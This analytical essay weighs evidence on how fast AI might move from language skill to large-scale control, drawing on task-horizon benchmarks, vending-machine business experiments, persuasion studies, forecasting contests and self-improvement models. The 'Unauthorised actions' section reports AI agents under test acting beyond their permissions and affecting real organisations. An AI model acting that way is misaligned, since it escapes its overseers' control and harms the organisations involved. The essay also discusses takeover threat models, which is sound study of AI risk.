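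In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the blogger Ramez Naam argues that this makes the horizons badly misleading. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. From these he estimates that models could complete real internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates for the strongest models on METR's scale are roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

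Part of the gap arises because the people METR chose start each task with little background, like new employees. Naam says that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that would still leave METR's figures three or four times too long. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That evidence is weaker, since researchers probably give harder jobs to better models, which could keep the success rate on one-hour jobs flat while the models improve.

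Results from GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026, are another reason for caution. The test covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and agents have up to eight hours to work in a realistic environment. In the finance tasks, for example, they have to find what they need among thousands of files. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and no model completed any of the legal ones, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir.

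Safety filters lowered some of these scores. Without the three fields in which the filters were active, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of third. Law wasn't one of those fields, so the filters don't explain the zeros there. The firms that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI companies, which gives them a commercial interest in finding work that models can't yet do.

METR has tried to measure judgement directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the group's tests. In one task, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),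 some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. Harth had expected this difference, but he had also expected slower growth on checkable tasks.

### Running a shop

Running a business tests sustained action better than a single task does, because the manager has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a very simple simulated business, a vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and collects the money. Each of these jobs is easy, but the models often did worse as the simulation went on.

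The models could do each part of the job but couldn't reliably keep doing it. The better ones made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. A model might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then get stuck in a long series of irrelevant actions from which it rarely recovered. Running out of working memory doesn't explain these breakdowns, because they didn't coincide with the point at which the memory filled up.

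Anthropic tried the same idea in the real world with Project Vend. For about a month in 2025, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. The model found suppliers for unusual products, but it lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15, saying it would keep the request in mind.

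A second phase, which Anthropic described that December, used newer models and better tools for keeping records and checking costs. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although staff could still persuade the model to consider foolish deals. Part of the improvement came from procedures people had added, such as requiring the model to look up prices before quoting one. An AI trying to control something against people's wishes would have to devise such procedures itself.

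Larger operations remain difficult. In *AutoVend* (October 2026), one agent manages 20 simulated vending machines in factories, offices and homes and on a campus. The machines share a warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money and takes time. Four of the five models tested did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. Many current models could probably write such a program if asked. If so, they lacked the judgement to see that the job called for one.

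Managing even 20 machines, without staff or competitors, is a small part of running a business. More than three years after GPT-4, these experiments place models at the lowest level of that job.

### Doing research without help

Research also matters to the small-step claim because the rapid self-improvement that Bensinger expected would require an AI to be good at AI research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They call these tests shadow evaluations. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in their training data. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question,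 and the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both pieces of work.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have been reluctant to accept an approach very different from their own. Still, the test is closer to real research than a programming exercise or peer review, where a tired reviewer may accept a weak paper. Its result also matches METR's later finding about judgement. The agents could build whatever an experiment required but were much worse at deciding which experiments would answer the question.

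AI can speed up research without doing it alone. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As of October 2026, METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

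Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend on staff and on computing for experiments.

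Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress had only about doubled. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so 12 may be too high. The difference could also be real, if the work that AI speeds up is not the work that limits progress.

### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, before and after the adoption. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

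The increase shrank as the work got closer to a finished product. Developers started about 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works. Quartz (2026), reporting on the working paper, gave figures of 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total app use.

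They explain this by the human work that remains. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for releasing it. The economists estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula for combining two inputs shows how strong that limit can be. If A is AI effort, H is human effort, and both start at 1 with equal weight, then

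output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Raising A without limit increases output by only 26%. The example assumes equal weights, but it shows how a very large gain in one part of a job can add little to the result.

This supports the large-step view, especially Narayanan and Kapoor's description of a long causal chain between a capable AI and its effects. A machine that writes code ten times as fast doesn't gain ten times the influence. However, this limit applies only while AI can't do the human part. If a later model could also choose the projects and review the code, H in the formula would no longer be fixed, and output could rise suddenly after years of modest growth. App use, which has not risen, would be harder to increase, because people have limited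 time to spend on apps.

### Persuading people

An AI would need to influence people to win an election or to direct a state through its officials. Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would help much with this. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform people who use AI tools.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested AI against human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament.

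AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts could choose their topics, do research beforehand and practise for hours, and were offered bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm tried to raise real money for Save the Children, and AI was more than three times as effective.

The advantage seems to come mainly from giving people more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length, which suggests that the models hadn't found a way of arguing unknown to people. But outside an experiment, an AI doesn't have to write at human speed, and it can talk to millions of people at once.

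The result is strong evidence against the idea that human persuaders are already close to the limit. Defenders of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the prediction was about people with AI tools, and that canvassers might do as well as the chatbot if they let a chatbot write their messages. That seems likely, but the chatbot would still be doing the persuading.

Winning an election takes much more than persuading one person in a text conversation. Voters hear from both sides, listen to friends and often ignore strangers who want to discuss politics. An opposing candidate could use the same models, and then neither side might gain much. A leader also needs people to keep cooperating for years, which depends on trust as well as on winning arguments. The experiments show that AI is better than human professionals at persuading people in text conversations, which is one of the abilities an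 election requires.

### Predicting events

Control also requires some idea of what will happen next. In forecasting tournaments, people and programs give probabilities for future events, such as a government falling or a price rising. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

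The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually compares the accuracy of human and AI forecasters. In October 2025 its superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Programs had therefore passed most human forecasters but not the best, and both results predate the models of 2026.

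Barak and Edelman's argument is about much longer forecasts. The ForecastBench questions settled by then concerned events no more than about a year ahead, so the results can't show how a better forecaster would do over ten years, and testing that takes ten years. Forecasting is also only part of what a planner needs. Tournament forecasters predict what will happen if they do nothing, whereas someone trying to control events has to know how each possible action would change them.

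### Unauthorised actions

In 2026 AI agents under test also took unauthorised actions that affected real organisations. The Indian Express lists this among a series of incidents that form the background to calls for slower development. These incidents show that an AI can have effects outside the environment its developers meant to confine it to. Existing institutions had assumed that a system under test would act only where somebody had allowed it to, and that assumption is central to the view that AI does nothing until somebody deploys it.

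The incidents don't show that any agent could control an organisation once people there noticed and resisted. But they make the business experiments less reassuring, because an AI that can get resources without permission doesn't need to earn them by running a shop well.

### How far the record supports either side

When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, it could discuss almost any subject in fluent English, but METR later estimated its horizon for software work at three and a half minutes. Its ability to carry out work was far behind its ability to handle language, which counts strongly against Bensinger's version of the claim if language competence is the starting point.

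A defender of the original 2010 comment can accept all this, because most of the few decades it allowed are still to come. Since GPT-4, the horizon has grown more than 250-fold on one kind of work, and models have gone from losing money in a real shop to roughly breaking even or better. Sceptics who cited a failure as evidence of a lasting limit have often had to find another example within a year or two.

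But models have improved fastest on tasks that a program can mark and a model can practise. Large-scale control also involves choosing what to attempt, keeping an organisation going and recovering from mistakes that nobody points out. The relevant evidence on these abilities comes from AutoVend, the two unpublished papers and METR's tests of judgement. Models are still worse at these things than people or simple programs, and researchers have not tested them for long enough to establish how fast they are improving.

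The abilities have also arrived in an unexpected order. Winning an election is a much larger job than running a few vending machines, yet models surpassed professional persuaders while most of them still ran a small network of machines less well than a fixed set of rules did. So an AI's failure at a small job is weak evidence that it lacks the abilities needed for a larger one. People could also supply the abilities it lacks. A political party with competent organisers doesn't need a model that can manage a warehouse, but it might gain a great deal from one that can talk to every voter.

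## From the size of the step to a forecast in years

The time AI will take to acquire the abilities it still lacks is the size of the step divided by the speed at which developers cover it, so a list of those abilities isn't enough for a forecast. A large step can take less time than a small one. AlphaZero passed through the whole range of human skill at Go in hours, while programs for diagnosing eye disease took about ten years to cover the last short distance to expert level.

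People often argue about the size of the step and then give a forecast in years. Harth identified something that language models lack, which bears on the size of the step, but his forecast of ten to fifteen years also required a guess about how fast researchers would supply it. Bensinger expected understanding and power to arrive together because he expected rapid self-improvement, which is a claim about speed. He could have agreed with Harth about the size of the step and still expected a machine to take it quickly.

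In a wider sample, people also disagreed more about the future than about the present. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about existential risk, and found that optimists and pessimists rarely differed over current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the much more pessimistic computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology, but not about how fast new capabilities will arrive or whether people could recover from failures.

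### Ten more doublings

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A ten-year task takes 20,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year, which is 1,250 times as long. From 16 hours, the horizon would have to double about 10.3 times to reach that length, so a forecast in years depends heavily on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | From 16 to 2,000 hours (one working year) | From 16 to 20,000 hours (ten working years) |
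|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 7 months | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |

The 89 days are METR's estimate for the period since 2024, and the seven months are its earlier estimate for the trend since 2019. The middle figure is close to the UK AI Security Institute's. It also fits the round numbers in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), from the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, which puts the horizon at 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and about six hours in 2025. Each figure is eight to ten times the one before, so the horizon doubles every three and a half to four months.

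Two people who disagree tenfold about how long a task AI must handle will disagree by only a year or two about the date, provided they agree on the doubling time. But if the horizon grew by 16 hours a year instead of doubling, it would take about 1,250 years to reach 20,000 hours, or ten years of work. Even if the horizon keeps doubling and the next doubling takes four months, it would reach ten years in about 2.2 years if each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and in about 5.6 years if each took 10% more.

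None of these figures is a forecast of large-scale control. The trend could slow, because companies have been increasing their training compute four- to fivefold a year and will eventually run short of money or electricity. The starting point is uncertain, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The figures also assume a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon is only about four hours, and starting from there adds two doublings, or six to 14 months.

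Being able to do long tasks is also different from having power over other people. A scholar can spend ten years compiling a dictionary without gaining control of a country. An AI might gain control by succeeding at many short tasks, or it might be able to do ten-year tasks alone and still lose to people who noticed what it was doing.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the speed

Yudkowsky set out the main argument for acceleration in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013). He asked what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to improve itself. If each improvement helps the AI find a larger one, progress speeds up until something outside this process limits it. He took human evolution as evidence that the returns don't fall off sharply, because natural selection seems to have kept making our ancestors smarter without taking longer and longer for each gain.

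Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, argued for a more gradual course in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, somebody will probably build a mediocre one, and companies will use it. He therefore expected large effects on the economy before progress became explosive, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He thought the evolutionary comparison was misleading because natural selection had not favored chimpanzees for being good at technology. Engineers try to make every generation of AI useful, so they are less likely to make an enormous gain all at once.

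Gradual progress can still be very fast. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. Christiano now seems to expect fast progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted in a podcast in late 2026 that progress would become very rapid very soon, and that AIs might take over within six to 12 months.

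Both have been partly right so far. AI's abilities have improved through many visible stages, as Christiano expected, and people have used the intermediate systems. But the effect on the wider economy has been small. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If AI research took off in 2027, there would not have been the years of extraordinary economic growth beforehand that Christiano's account led people to expect as a warning.

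### Whether the loop sustains itself

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much a better AI speeds up the search for the next improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to quantify this. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

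In simplified form, their condition is

return to research × research gained per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first term compares growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the term 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and put the third term at about 6.5, which means that making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points to a model's score. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point gain, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

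Nobody has measured that middle term directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use a substitute. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. That is too low, because 15% a point would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

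The engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the loop is probably even further from sustaining itself. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is increasing.

The conclusion is also sensitive to the other inputs. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. Changing only that figure raises the first term to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort has probably also grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

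"Not yet self-sustaining" is therefore only a best guess. In a July note published by METR (2026), two co-authors called their calibration very loose. They listed several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

It could fizzle if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the computing. If AI almost eliminates the computing needed for one, overall efficiency almost doubles, and further progress then depends on the other. The need for experiments, which limited Luuk's simulated scientists, could have a similar effect, because AI companies also need computing to test their ideas. Opposition outside the companies matters too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American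 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The most important complication for the small-step claim is that the loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses. A model could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at running an organisation. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The acceleration could still spread to other abilities if, for example, the narrow system discovered how to build models that learn from far fewer examples.

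People watching the pace of progress might not notice that the loop had become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When this number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one generation of AI to the next. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

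### Davidson's model of the step

A forecasting model needs a unit for the size of the step, and Tom Davidson chose effective computing, which is the physical computing used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how much more effective computing developers would need to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was 10,000 times as much, but he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

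He based the estimate on several pieces of weak evidence:

- **Language models.** OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of roughly 100,000.
- **Brains.** A brain that is 10% bigger seems to go with about five extra IQ points. Extended "heroically", as he puts it, this gives 120 points for a brain ten times the size, and suggests a factor of ten to 100.
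- **Long tasks.** If doing every task requires training on work that lasts months, and doing 20% of them doesn't, the factor could exceed 100,000.
- **Workplaces.** Companies often have to reorganise a job before they can automate part of it. AI that is useful enough to be worth that trouble may already be close to doing the whole job, which would make the factor smaller.

The evidence from brains uses differences between people to estimate a distance for machines, so it has the same problems as premise 2. It also lowers the central estimate, so someone who rejected it would probably expect a larger step.

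Davidson then divided the distance by the speed. If AI gave no help with research or the economy, he expected effective computing to grow about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A more detailed economic model raised that to 12 years. When he let AI automate part of the research and the economy as it improved, the time to cover the same distance fell to five years. He also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median was about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

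Davidson's three years start when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, which is well beyond language competence. In 2023, when GPT-4 came out, he thought the figure was less than 1%, so the three years leave out the time from understanding language to automating the first 20%. The end point, AI that can replace all human cognitive work, is closer to control, because he believed such AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. Like Karnofsky, he was thinking of a huge number of copies. He separately estimated that it would take less than a year to go from AI that matches human professionals at everything to AI that is far better than them.

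The rates of progress in the model now look too low. Davidson assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two and a half years, but most of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected show efficiency at least tripling each year. If training computing also grows four- to fivefold a year, effective computing grows 12- to 15-fold. At that pace developers would cover a factor of 10,000 in about three and a half years, even without further acceleration. This calculation shows only what recent rates imply, since outsiders have little reliable data on training runs since 2024.

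In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed the theory further by studying two feedback loops together. Progress in one field of research can speed up others, and higher economic output can pay for more research, as in the 2023 model. They found growth becomes explosive if the two loops combined outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simple simulation, they automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, but the simulation suggests that automating software research could have enormous effects even if AI could do little other work.

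### Dates for human-level AI

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates because its forecasters expect AI to greatly speed up AI research. They forecast several milestones separately. The first is an automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

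By August the AI Futures Project was estimating the date in three ways: from time horizons, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. For the third method, Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that this gain was doubling every five months. He guessed that an automated coder would correspond to making them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. But he thought AI might currently make programmers as little as 1.04 times as fast, and starting from there would add almost two years.

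All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admitted they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. That is a large revision to base on a report whose evidence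 outsiders can't fully check. Mowshowitz put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a much later median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel used a demanding definition, which requires the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. An AI could therefore be superhuman at AI research for years without qualifying.

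The definition of a milestone can change its forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the difference is that full automation would also require employers to put the machines to work. Rewording a question about the same milestone can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

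In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come from slow adoption, however quickly the models improve. A date for human-level AI therefore matters much less to them than to the AI Futures Project.

### The interval afterwards

We can't tell from any of these dates how long it would take to get from human-level AI to large-scale control. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2050 and control a month later, or human-level AI in 2027 and no control for decades.

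Forecasts of the later interval are even less certain than the dates. The AI Futures Project forecasts it separately, as the time from an automated coder to AI that matches the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and then to superintelligence. In August its forecasters changed their forecasting model to account for the need to train a new AI before a better algorithm helps, which lengthened the interval somewhat. Brendan Halstead also raised the time from coder to expert to at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, because real research may involve delays that the forecasting model omits. Superintelligence is still a level of ability, so inferring control from it also requires premise 4.

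How plausible the small-step claim looks depends on which period one counts. Going from language competence in 2023 to a superhuman researcher in 2027 would take four years. Counting from 2023 to the panel's date of 2050 gives 27 years, still less than the 40 that chess programs took to go from legal play to world champion. If control followed soon after, the 2010 commenter's loose forecast could be right even on the panel's timetable. Bensinger's prediction of a very short interval between understanding and power would be wrong on either timetable.

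### Evidence that should change people's minds

The case for a short interval would be stronger if AI companies published controlled measurements showing that each extra capability point raised research productivity by well over 15%. Those measurements would need to cover complete research projects, because engineers' estimates of their own speed have been unreliable. Repeating the test by Kirgis and colleagues on unpublished research questions would also help. If later agents began to choose experiments that the original authors considered useful, those agents would have gained some of the judgement that models have lacked.

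If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months on a new and longer set of METR tasks, that would also favour a short interval, especially if people marked the work instead of a program. Similar progress in running businesses against competitors would favour one too. If models kept improving at mathematics and code but hardly improved at running businesses and planning research, the acceleration would look narrow, and the step to control would probably take longer.

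The most informative evidence for a long interval would be if an automated coder replaced a company's human programmers and the company's AI progress was no faster two years later. That would suggest that the feedback loop is weak. Evidence that progress slowed in proportion whenever companies bought fewer chips would also support a long interval, because it would mean that better algorithms couldn't make up for missing hardware.

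By contrast, a year without a superhuman researcher might be only weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast, because the project assumes that companies go as fast as they technically can. If companies or governments deliberately slow down and 2027 passes without such a researcher, the forecast will not have failed. A missed date after a year of unrestrained spending would be much stronger evidence against it.
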